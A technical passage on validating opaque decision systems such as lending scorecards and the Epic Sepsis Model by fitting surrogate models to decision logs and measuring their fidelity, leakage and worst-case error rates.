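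Real inputs are rarely independent. Income, savings and credit scores tend to rise together, which makes it more likely that one applicant is stronger than another on all of them. Ties also help, for example when most patients have a normal result on a test. So 1 in 4,096 is a guide to how quickly coverage can shrink, and the validator should measure actual coverage by counting how many logged cases could have been settled from the rest of the log.

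The method can still work when some fields are blank. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends Horty's model to cases with unknown inputs. For example, when a new applicant's credit score is missing, the model still implies a refusal if an earlier applicant was refused despite having the highest possible credit score and being at least as strong on everything else.

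The log can also conflict with the assumption. If the system approved one applicant and refused another who was at least as strong on every recorded input, either the system is not monotone or the log is missing something, such as a change of version or the applicants' reserves. Such a pair can imply opposite rulings on a third case, as in an example from trade-secret law in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025).

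Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often this happens by calculating consistency, the share of cases that no other case contradicts. Consistency was 8.1% on 5,873 records of US defendants, labelled by whether the person reoffended within two years. One 49-year-old woman with no prior offences reoffended, and her case alone contradicted those of 2,296 people who did not. But these labels are real outcomes, and there is no reason to expect reoffending to follow precedent. When the researchers kept only age and prior offences and relabelled the cases with a fixed rule, consistency rose to 100%. Six of the 907 distinct cases were then enough to decide every case that the full set could decide.

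COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts, had given the same defendants risk scores, which count as rulings here. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues found the scores highly inconsistent and argued that the data lacked important inputs. The program's recommended supervision levels were much more consistent.

A deterministic system with a complete log can also fail the test if an input doesn't always affect the ruling in the same direction. One dataset in the 2024 study uses a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The benefit requires the hospital to be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so greater distance helps some claimants and hurts others. In a simplified version of that data, a single refusal contradicted every approval. Blood pressure causes a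 similar problem in medicine, because very low and very high values can both be bad signs. The validator can often fix this by splitting the input in two, such as the amount above the normal range and the amount below it.

The largest test on real decisions is *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, by Nouwens, Borg and Prakken. They used 30,584 decisions by medical experts on whether people were fit to drive. Precedent settled 2,926 of the 7,630 test cases (38%) and matched the experts' decision in 2,742 of those (94%). Of the remaining cases, 2,657 contained free text, which the method could not rank.

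A 6% error rate is high for a method meant to settle cases, and copying the decision in the most similar past case did slightly better. Copying was right in 91.8% of all test cases, while a combined method, which used precedent where it applied and the most similar case elsewhere, was right in 91.2%. The two methods differ only on the cases that precedent settled, so precedent got 43 more of those wrong. Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame contradictions in the records, since only 54.5% of the cases they could rank were consistent. Different experts may have judged similar drivers differently, which a deterministic system would not do. These results support measuring the consistency of a system's log first and trusting precedent only where consistency is close to 100%.

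### Fitting a surrogate

Most validators will not be able to assume a linear score, and precedent will leave many of their cases undecided, so they will need a surrogate that predicts a ruling for every case. Choosing a surrogate also means making an assumption about the system, though a less visible one.

An additive model is the closest to a scorecard. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

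score = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

The effect of debt can rise, level off or jump, but it can't depend on the applicant's age unless the validator adds a term for that pair of inputs. A decision tree instead splits the cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether debt exceeds 40% of income. Each test is chosen to make the rulings within each resulting group as uniform as possible. A tree can represent combinations of inputs without added terms, but it needs many tests to approximate a smooth curve. Boosted trees can fit both curves and combinations, but they need more cases to do so reliably.

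These models also behave differently outside the range of the logged cases. If no logged applicant has debts above 60% of income, a tree predicts the same ruling for an applicant at 90% as for an otherwise identical one at 60%, while an additive model with a straight-line term for debt continues the slope. The log contains no rulings in that range to support either prediction. If the validator believes that the system is monotone, common boosted-tree software can force the surrogate to be monotone too, which stops it from learning implausible reversals from a few odd cases.

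For the hypothetical lender, the validator might start by taking the earliest 19,000 cases, with each input as it was at the time of the ruling, and dividing them into five parts. For each candidate setting, such as the number of trees, the validator fits the surrogate to four parts and measures its errors on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The validator then fits the surrogate to all 19,000 cases using the setting with the smallest average error. The validator uses none of the latest 1,000 cases in this process.

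The fitting software needs a loss, a formula for how bad an error is. For stored scores the usual choice is squared error,

L = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Ŝᵢ)²

where Sᵢ is the system's score on case i and Ŝᵢ is the surrogate's. For yes-or-no rulings it is log loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for an approval and pᵢ is the surrogate's estimated probability of one. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

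Squared error uses the full scores, but it counts an error of a given size the same anywhere on the scale. With a cut-off of 600, an error of 30 points on an applicant who scores 750 doesn't change the predicted ruling, while an error of five points on one who scores 602 can reverse it. A validator who cares about rulings can give more weight to cases near the cut-off. The predictor will then fit other cases less well, which will matter if the lender later moves the cut-off.

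### A nearly ideal log

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides the best available measurement of how well a surrogate can perform when the log is complete. Liu and Yang used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical inputs for 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995. Each kind was trained separately to predict death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight models. They then made three flawed copies of each model, each with one deliberate fault, for a total of 32 models.

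One surrogate was a conventional regression, fitted by least squares to predict each model's log-odds from the earlier patients' inputs. On the log-odds scale, 0 means a 50% risk and each step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The regression had 42 terms: smooth curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke began, straight-line terms for the other inputs, and two interactions. On the 7,686 later patients, its R² against the models' outputs averaged 0.959.

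| Kind of model | Mean R², 42-term surrogate | Mean R², language model's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| All 32 models | 0.959 | 0.976 |

(An explainable boosting machine is an additive model, here with up to ten interactions, that builds its curves by boosting.)

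The surrogate used only real patients' inputs and the models' outputs on them, so 0.959 is close to what a validator could get from a complete log with stored scores. It is probably near the best that such a simple surrogate can do in practice, because the log-odds were exact, no input was missing and no model changed version. The surrogate also had an advantage with the logistic regressions, because it used the same two interactions as they did. All the patients came from one trial with one set of entry rules, so most of the later ones were new cases from much the same population. The result is only weak evidence of how the surrogate would do in a hospital with different patients.

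GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, produced the other surrogates. It had no access to patient records, but it could submit made-up patients to each model and read the predictions. Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 and were more faithful for 28 of the 32 models, but they had a median of 128 terms, about three times as many. Liu and Yang did not fit a 128-term surrogate to the patients' inputs, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of queries from that of a larger formula.

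They also asked the language model to list problems in each model, without telling it that they had planted any. Each planted fault was a group of patients whose risk the model understated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point. The language model audited each model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, in which the reversed factor had the smallest effect of those used. The researchers also wrote a script, knowing which kinds of fault to look for, and it found all 24. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether it would notice a kind of fault they didn't name.

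Its reports were much less reliable as a list of things to fix. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something real. In 412 cases the effect was present but smaller than the threshold, and in another 79 it held for at least 5% of patients. The researchers could not find the effects described in the other 164, which were 15% of all checkable reports. Runs on the models without planted faults produced an average of 17.3 reports, compared with 10.0 for runs on the faulty models.

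The study also shows that an accurate description of a system can include relationships that don't hold in reality. The language model identified 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models, but only 68 (11%) held in the later patients. The rest were presumably mostly noise that the models had learned. A predictor of rulings has to reproduce this noise, because it will affect the system's rulings on new patients too.

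### Real systems without queries

Outside an experiment, the validator often cannot submit made-up cases, and the log may be incomplete. Auditing under these conditions dates back to at least 2018, when Tan and colleagues fitted one additive model to a system's scores and another to the real outcomes, using the same cases and inputs. They then compared the two models' curves. Where the curves differ, the system may be giving an input more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

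Predicting rulings requires only the model fitted to the scores. The researchers tried four kinds of surrogate on several real scores and measured their typical error (root mean squared error) on held-out cases.

| Score | Scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loan rating | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police risk score | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
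| COMPAS reoffending score | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

(A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data.)

The study used data that Lending Club, an online lender, published on the loans it financed from 2007 to 2011. Letting the surrogate model fit curves instead of straight lines reduced its error by a fifth, while letting it combine inputs made little further difference. The rating therefore seems to have been close to a sum of separate effects, one for each recorded input. A surrogate fitted to these data predicts the ratings of accepted loans, but it has no examples of applications that Lending Club rejected.

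With COMPAS, every surrogate was off by about two points on a ten-point scale. The random forest was more flexible but not much more accurate, so the error probably wasn't due to the surrogates being too simple. The log was probably long enough too, since adding 3,000 people to the fitting data only reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people only raised it to 2.1. These results suggest that the data lacks inputs the system used.

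Tan and colleagues also devised a test for inputs missing from the log. Suppose a lender's system uses cash reserves, reserves help to predict default, and the log omits them. The surrogate will make large errors on applicants with unusual reserves, and so will the model fitted to actual defaults, so the two sets of errors should be correlated. For COMPAS, the correlation was small but clearly positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.13. For Lending Club, they could not distinguish it from zero.

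Passing this test is limited evidence, because the test cannot detect an input that the system uses but that does not help predict the outcome. Such an input harms a surrogate just as much as one that does. The test also needs real outcomes, which a validator may not have for recent loans and will never have for refused ones. The Lending Club data passed, yet the best surrogate was off by about 2.5 points on a 34-point range. Version changes may explain part of that error, since the company said it refreshed its models periodically.

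When the log does contain the inputs that the system uses, a surrogate can often distinguish them from the rest. The Chicago police data had 16 inputs, but the police said their score used only eight. The additive surrogate received all 16 and gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex. A surrogate is much less likely to use race as a proxy when the log already contains the inputs that race would stand in for.

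### Errors concentrated in a small group

All of these figures are averages, which can hide errors in a small group, as they did earlier for the lender's self-employed applicants. The losses used to fit the surrogates are averages too, so a small group has little influence on the fit. The hypothetical lender has about 380 self-employed applicants with short records among the 19,000 cases used for fitting. Suppose the system refuses them all but approves similar applicants with longer records. If the validator's settings require at least 1,000 cases in each final group of a tree, the 380 have to share a group with at least 620 others. If the system approved those others, the tree will predict approval for all 380.

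The same can happen with scores. In the stroke study, one kind of planted fault lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group of 6% to 13% of patients. A surrogate that was perfect except for missing such a shift in 6% of patients would have a mean squared error of 0.06 × 1² = 0.06. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2, R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97, which most readers would consider excellent. Yet if the surrogate predicts a 50% risk for a patient in that group, the model's actual output is 27%.

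A validator can look for such groups directly. The script in the stroke study searched for combinations of up to three conditions, each covering 2% to 50% of patients, where the model's log-odds differed by at least 0.5 from what the inputs' separate effects implied. This search needs only inputs and scores, so a validator could run it on a log, but it can't assess combinations that the log doesn't contain. It's better to specify groups that matter for legal or business reasons, such as the new business owners whom the lender wants to attract, before fitting the predictor, and to report the predictor's fidelity on each one separately.

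### A discriminatory rule low in the tree

Some validators prefer a single small tree as a surrogate because people can read it. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) proves that such a tree can make blatant discrimination look unimportant. In the paper's example, a fictional bank lends only to elves with high salaries and never to ogres. A regulator fits a tree to the bank's rulings and, to keep it readable, looks only at the first few levels.

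Each question in the tree is the one that gives the lowest average Gini impurity across the resulting groups, weighted by their size. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and for a group with a share p of approvals it equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)². In the example, six of ten applicants are elves and five have high salaries. Splitting by salary gives an average impurity of 0.24 and splitting by species gives 0.30, so the tree splits by salary first, although the bank requires applicants to be elves and have high salaries.

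In general, if the share of elves is pₑ and the share with high salaries is pₛ, and the two are independent, then

impurity(species) − impurity(salary) = 2pₑpₛ(pₑ − pₛ)

The tree therefore splits first on whichever condition fewer applicants meet. The same holds for any number of independent conditions. A bank that chooses the sample can include so many elves that the split on species comes last, below the levels that the regulator reads.

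Letting the regulator choose the sample doesn't fully solve the problem. If ogres make up 20% of the sample and the bank has four conditions including species, the bank can approve almost 41% of applicants (0.8⁴) with the species question still at the bottom of the tree. Another proof covers a subtler bank that refuses everyone with a low salary, lends to everyone with a high salary, and lends to elves but not ogres in between. If the groups are the same size, up to half of all ogres can be denied a loan because of their species before species becomes the first question in the tree.

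The proofs concern what a reader notices in the tree, and the full tree would still predict all of these rulings correctly. Cutting the tree short makes its predictions less accurate. Suppose 10% of applicants are ogres and half of each group has a high salary. A tree that stops after the salary question predicts approval for every high earner. It is wrong only about high-earning ogres, who are 5% of applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong about half of all ogres.

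Wilhelm and Zweig's results are also narrower than the title might suggest. They assume independent inputs, trees grown with the Gini measure and banks with very simple rules, and they did not test the results on real data. They expect the approach to extend easily to other kinds of surrogate but do not prove it. An additive model, for example, has no lower levels where an input could be hidden. But without a term that combines species and salary, it would reduce the subtler bank's rule to an average penalty for ogres. Wilhelm and Zweig also point out that counting approvals by group would expose a bank that never lends to ogres. A validator can do this from the log, without a surrogate, if the log records the group.

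## Choosing a test that resembles the new cases

A held-out test measures fidelity only on cases like the ones it contains. The latest 1,000 rulings in the hypothetical lender's log are a reasonable guide to next week's applications, but a poor guide to the new business owners the lender wants to attract, because only 20 of those rulings involve similar applicants. The validator can get better evidence from the same log by holding out different cases.

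### Random and date splits

A random split holds out cases picked by chance, so the test set has the same mix of cases as the fitting data. This is a suitable test when the new cases come from the same population. But if anything changed while the log was being collected, a random split will partly hide the change.

In the earlier example of a debt limit lowered after the first 15,000 cases, a test on the latest 1,000 finds 60 errors, all among the 6% of applicants between the new limit and the old one. A random 1,000 would include only about 250 rulings made under the new limit. About 15 of those would be for applicants between the two limits, so the same mistake would cause about 15 errors instead of 60. Fidelity could then look as high as 98.5% when it is at most 94% for next week's applicants.

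A date split, such as the one in the stroke study, avoids this by holding out the latest cases. It also detects gradual changes in who applies. It can't show the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet, and a single test period may have unusually few changes. It is more informative to repeat the test, fitting to the first 10,000 cases and testing on the next 1,000, then fitting to the first 11,000 and testing on the next 1,000, and so on. In the example, fidelity would drop by about six points between the fifth and sixth tests, when the limit changed.

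### The same person on both sides

Both kinds of split can have leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the fitting data and makes the result look too good. This usually happens because the same person appears in the log more than once.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much the way data is split into training and test sets can affect a model's test accuracy. They used recordings of brain activity from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut each recording into two-second pieces and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart. When they assigned pieces to the training and test sets at random, the network was right on 99.8% of test pieces. When they kept all of a person's pieces in the same set, it was right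 on 53.0%, which they could not distinguish from guessing.

The network had presumably learned to recognise individual people. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) tested this explanation on recordings from people with and without depression. The researchers trained a model only to identify individuals, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. This separated the two groups perfectly.

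The size of the inflation varies a lot. In a second experiment, on seizure detection, Brookshire and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when they put different patients in the training and test sets. In the depression data, the AUC fell only from 0.9996 to 0.939. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance.) A validator therefore can't correct a leaky result by subtracting a standard amount. Leaky results are also common. Of the 63 published studies that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed, only 17 clearly avoided the problem.

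Randomly splitting a hospital log is especially likely to leave near-duplicates of test cases in the fitting data. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), calculates a new score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 93 scores per patient at the University of Michigan. Suppose a validator puts a random 5% of these scores in the test set. For any test score, there is only a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance that the scores immediately before and after it are also both in the test set. Almost every test score therefore has a neighbour in the fitting data from 15 minutes earlier or later, and a surrogate can predict the test score well by copying that neighbour.

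The brain-recording studies measured diagnostic accuracy, but leakage can inflate fidelity in the same way, often through inputs that the log omits. Suppose a system refuses a borrower because of low cash reserves, which the log doesn't record, and the borrower applies again a month later. A flexible surrogate can predict the second ruling correctly by matching the borrower's unusual combination of age, income and loan size to the earlier refusal, without having learned anything about reserves. If 300 of 1,000 test cases are repeat applications that the surrogate gets right in this way, and it is right on 90% of the other 700, its measured fidelity is 93%, but its fidelity for new borrowers is 90%.

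The remedy is to keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split, as *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* recommends for repeat admissions and serial blood tests. A split by date needs the same precaution, because someone who applied in March may apply again in May. The same record can also appear under different names. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, several models reached 100% accuracy when the researchers did not remove duplicate recordings. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* says that steps such as choosing inputs and filling in missing values should use only the fitting data.

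The one exception is when the validator wants to predict the next score of patients already in the log. The fitting data should then include their earlier scores, because these will be available when the predictor is in use.

### Holding out a hospital or branch

When the new cases come from a different population, the test that most resembles them is to fit the surrogate to all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site.

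The spread of the results is more useful than their average. Suppose a lender has eight branches of equal size, and fidelity is 96% at seven of them and 80% at the eighth, where many applicants are self-employed. The average is 94%, but fidelity could easily be 80% at a ninth branch with customers like those at the eighth. The test can't cover a site unlike any in the log. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, similarly warn that a medical AI's accuracy at one outside hospital does not guarantee its accuracy at another.

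### The Epic Sepsis Model

Most evidence on how much hospitals differ is about accuracy, and the Epic Sepsis Model is probably the best-known case. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while alerting on 18% of all stays.

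None of these figures measures how predictable the alerts were. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression with fixed coefficients. A validator with a log of every input and score could therefore probably have recovered the coefficients, as with the linear scores in the previous section, and predicted nearly all of the alerts, including the wrong ones.

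Accuracy also depends on how researchers define the outcome. Epic had reported better results, and a member of the Michigan team attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes (IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Using a different definition changes the AUC but not the alerts, so it doesn't affect fidelity.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Across nine networked hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and where more patients had several conditions (IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Because the model's coefficients were fixed, one good surrogate could in principle have predicted its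 scores at all nine hospitals, even where those scores predicted sepsis poorly.

Version 2, released in 2022, is more accurate but probably harder to predict. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it. Version 1 kept running in the background, so they could compare the two versions on the same patients. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At a threshold where version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

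That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Some of the difference must come from the patients. But tuning also gives the two sites different functions, so a surrogate fitted to Michigan's log may be wrong about a patient at Emory even if it would be right about the same patient at Michigan. A test that holds out one hospital would combine the errors caused by different patients with those caused by different functions. Logs from different hospitals may also come from different versions. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

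Accuracy studies give a validator one useful figure, the share of encounters that trigger an alert. At the 60% threshold, the published results imply alerts for about 19% of encounters at Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Always guessing "no alert" would therefore have a fidelity of 81% at Michigan and 95% at MetroHealth. A surrogate with a fidelity of 93% would clearly improve on that guess at Michigan but do worse than it at MetroHealth. The hospitals may use other thresholds in practice, so a validator would need to repeat this calculation with local figures.

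### Holding out a segment or product

Before a lender extends a system to a new product or type of customer, the validator can simulate the change by removing all cases of an existing product or customer type from the fitting data and testing the surrogate on them.

The hypothetical lender's log has about 400 self-employed applicants with short records. Suppose the system refuses all of them. A surrogate fitted without them might approve the 300 whose other inputs look strong, which would give a fidelity of 25% on the segment. This result suggests that the final surrogate could do badly on other groups that the log lacks altogether. It need not do as badly on the self-employed applicants with short records, since it will be fitted with most of them.

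The same method works for rare combinations. The validator can hold out everyone with both a high income and a recent missed payment, while keeping people with only one. If fidelity remains high, the system probably treats the two inputs separately, as a scorecard would.

The weakness of this test is that the system may apply different rules to the next segment. For example, holding out each group of borrowers with credit scores in turn would not show how Fannie Mae's system assesses applicants who have no score.

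### Fidelity by distance from the log

New cases don't always fall into a named segment. The validator can instead measure how far each one is from the nearest case in the fitting data. One common measure is

d(x) = minᵢ √ Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/sⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the new case's value on input j, xᵢⱼ is fitting case i's value, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of that input. Dividing by sⱼ stops inputs with large units, such as income in dollars, from dominating the total.

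The validator calculates d for every test case, groups the cases by distance and works out the fidelity of each group. The validator can also measure the new cases' distances before the system rules on them, because this requires only their inputs. The figures below are invented.

| Distance from nearest fitting case | Test cases | Fidelity | New applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 800 | 98% | 300 |
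| 1 to 2 | 180 | 90% | 400 |
| Over 2 | 20 | 70% | 300 |

Overall fidelity on the test is 96%. If fidelity at each distance is the same for the new applicants, the surrogate will match about 864 of the 1,000 rulings, or 86%. That estimate depends heavily on the 70% figure, which comes from only 20 cases, and the test provides no evidence about applicants further away than every test case.

Distance can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, fidelity was much lower at one end of the income range than at the other. A blank credit score changes only one input but may send the application to a different part of the system. Errors also cluster near the cut-off, so it helps to plot fidelity against how far the surrogate's output is from the cut-off too.

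Matching these tests to the five grades of novelty gives the following table.

| New cases | Most suitable test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases from the same population | Random split by person, or a date split if anything changed | Fidelity on cases unlike the log |
| Rare combinations of familiar inputs | Hold out similar combinations; compare fidelity by distance | Special rules for a combination not yet seen |
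| Changed population | Hold out one hospital or branch at a time | Fidelity at a site unlike all those in the log |
| New kind of case, or a new input | Hold out a whole segment or product | Rules that no logged case has triggered |
| Changed system | Date split at a known version change | The effect of a different update |

### Models that match on the log and differ elsewhere

When the log has no cases that resemble the new ones, even the best test can't show how accurate the predictions will be on the new cases. The validator can still find out how much a prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of surrogate.

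D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A related term, predictive multiplicity, refers to models of similar accuracy that give conflicting predictions for the same person.

In another of their medical experiments, a neural network used photographs of the retina to diagnose eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied significantly more on the unfamiliar camera (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual disease) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different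 calibration on the fifth, which no test on the familiar cameras would have shown.

The effect varies in strength. Across ten copies of a network for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary by more than chance would explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for three others.

Of the two 2026 studies of multiplicity in the opening section, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found that disagreement between models may be fairly mild, while Frohnapfel and colleagues showed that training every model on the same sample can hide disagreement. A validator therefore has to measure disagreement on the new cases themselves, with surrogates that differ in more than their random starting point.

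### Counting disagreements

The validator starts by fitting several surrogates of different kinds, such as an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network, each to a different random resample of the log. Leaving an input out of some of them also helps. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from their kidney-injury model, and it did just as well on ordinary test data. A surrogate with an input and one without it can therefore match the log equally well but give different predictions when that input changes.

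The validator next keeps only the surrogates whose fidelity on the most suitable held-out test is close to the best, for example within one percentage point. The validator then runs them all on the new cases and counts how often they disagree. This requires the new cases' inputs but none of the system's rulings on them.

If two surrogates disagree about a yes-or-no ruling, exactly one of them is wrong. Let D be the share of cases on which they disagree, B the share on which both are wrong, and e₁ and e₂ their error rates. Then

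e₁ + e₂ = D + 2B

Suppose both surrogates have an error rate of 4% on the held-out test and disagree on 5% of its cases, so B is 1.5%. Suppose they also disagree on 24% of the new business owners. Since B can't be negative, their average error rate on the new cases is at least 12%, three times the test rate. With more than two surrogates, the average error rate is at least the conflict ratio from the opening section, which is the share of surrogates in the minority on each case, averaged over all cases.

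This gives a minimum error but no maximum, because the validator cannot observe B. If the log has no applicants with short records and every surrogate approves such applicants, D is zero, even though B is 100% if the system refuses them all.

Errors of this kind can be very common. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. Pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. This increase was a clear warning, but the copies still agreed on 49.1% of the unusual photographs, and the average copy was right on only 25.9%. Both copies in a pair therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of the unusual photographs, which is nearly half of those on which they agreed.

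Copies of a larger classifier with extra training data disagreed with each other on 25.3% of the unusual photographs. The classifier was right on 52.0%, so pairs of copies gave the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%. The disagreement rate was half that of the smaller classifier, but the minimum rate of shared errors was almost the same. Here an error means misidentifying what a photograph shows, not mispredicting another system's ruling, but surrogates fitted to the same log can share mistakes in the same way.

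Looking at what the disputed cases have in common is more useful than taking a majority vote, since the majority can share a mistake. If most of the cases involve applicants with under two years of records, the validator can ask the vendor for the policy on those applicants or, if possible, submit a query about them.

The validator can also make agreement harder to reach by adding a surrogate with a plausible rule that no logged case contradicts. If every borrower in the log has a credit score, adding a rule that refuses anyone without one does not change how well a surrogate fits the log. The new surrogate will disagree with the original about any applicant without a score whom the original would approve.

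## Calculating how wrong the predictor could be

The hypothetical lender's validator has tested the finished surrogate on the latest 1,000 rulings. It was wrong on 20 of them, an observed error rate of 2%. It made no errors on the 20 self-employed applicants with short records, so the observed rate for that group is 0%. Both true rates could be higher. The group may also soon be much larger, because the lender plans to advertise to people who have just started a business.

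### Upper limits from a finite test

If the test cases are independent draws from one population, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. Suppose the surrogate makes k errors in n cases. The upper limit on its true error rate is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ δ

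Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n cases are errors. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends it as the standard way to report a test. With δ = 5%, the limit will be too low in at most one test in 20.

| Applicants in the test | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
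|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2.00% | 2.89% |
| Self-employed, short records | 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.91% |
| Everyone else | 980 | 20 | 2.04% | 2.95% |

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the limit for the self-employed group is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A surrogate that was wrong on about one in seven of these applicants would have a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The more familiar method, which adds two standard errors to the observed error rate, would give a limit of 0% here, because 20 identical results have no spread. Langford objects that no finite test can justify that much certainty.

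To lower the group's limit to 1%, the validator needs 299 such cases without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, that takes about 15,000 applications, or about 14,000 more if the first 20 cases count. If the surrogate makes one error, the validator needs 473 cases.

The log contains another 380 applicants of this kind, but the validator used them to fit the surrogate. The validator could instead apply the same five-part split used earlier to choose settings, this time to the whole log, which would give about 400 test cases from the group. These cases would be useful evidence, but the binomial limit would no longer strictly apply, because the five surrogates differ and share most of their training data. Langford notes that only weak general results exist for this kind of test.

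The limit also holds only if the validator chose the surrogate without looking at the test cases. If the validator instead tries ten surrogates on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, which makes 20 errors, that surrogate may simply have been lucky. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and raises the limit from 2.9% to 3.4%. There is no comparable correction for test cases that aren't independent, such as repeat applications by the same people.

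A validator who cannot get a low enough limit for every applicant can restrict the predictor to cases where it is reliable. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, train a small classifier, called a gate, to pick out inputs on which a surrogate can safely replace a more complex model. They use the binomial limit to decide how strict the gate should be. For example, if the surrogate fails on none of 300 accepted cases, the limit on its failure rate is 0.76% at 90% confidence. They define failure as a loss of accuracy, but note that the method would also work with fidelity.

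Uddin and colleagues' search for a threshold needs a change, though. It starts with the most permissive gate and tightens it until one passes, and they argue that this needs no correction for the number of attempts. They cite fixed-sequence testing, which allows a series of uncorrected tests only if the search stops at the first failure. Their search continues through failures until a gate passes, so each further attempt adds a chance of passing by luck. A validator should instead start with a strict gate that still accepts a few hundred cases, and loosen it until the first failure.

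### A different mix of applicants

Suppose half of next year's applicants are self-employed with short records, and the surrogate's error rate within each group stays the same. The validator can give each test case a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. The weight is 0.50/0.02 = 25 for the self-employed group and 0.50/0.98 = 0.51 for everyone else. With eᵢ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate next year is

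(1/n) Σ wᵢeᵢ = (20 × 0.51)/1,000 = 1.0%

The estimate has halved, even though the lender is moving towards the applicants the validator knows least about. Half the weight in the estimate is now on 20 cases that happened to include no errors.

The effective sample size gives a rough idea of how much information the weighting has cost:

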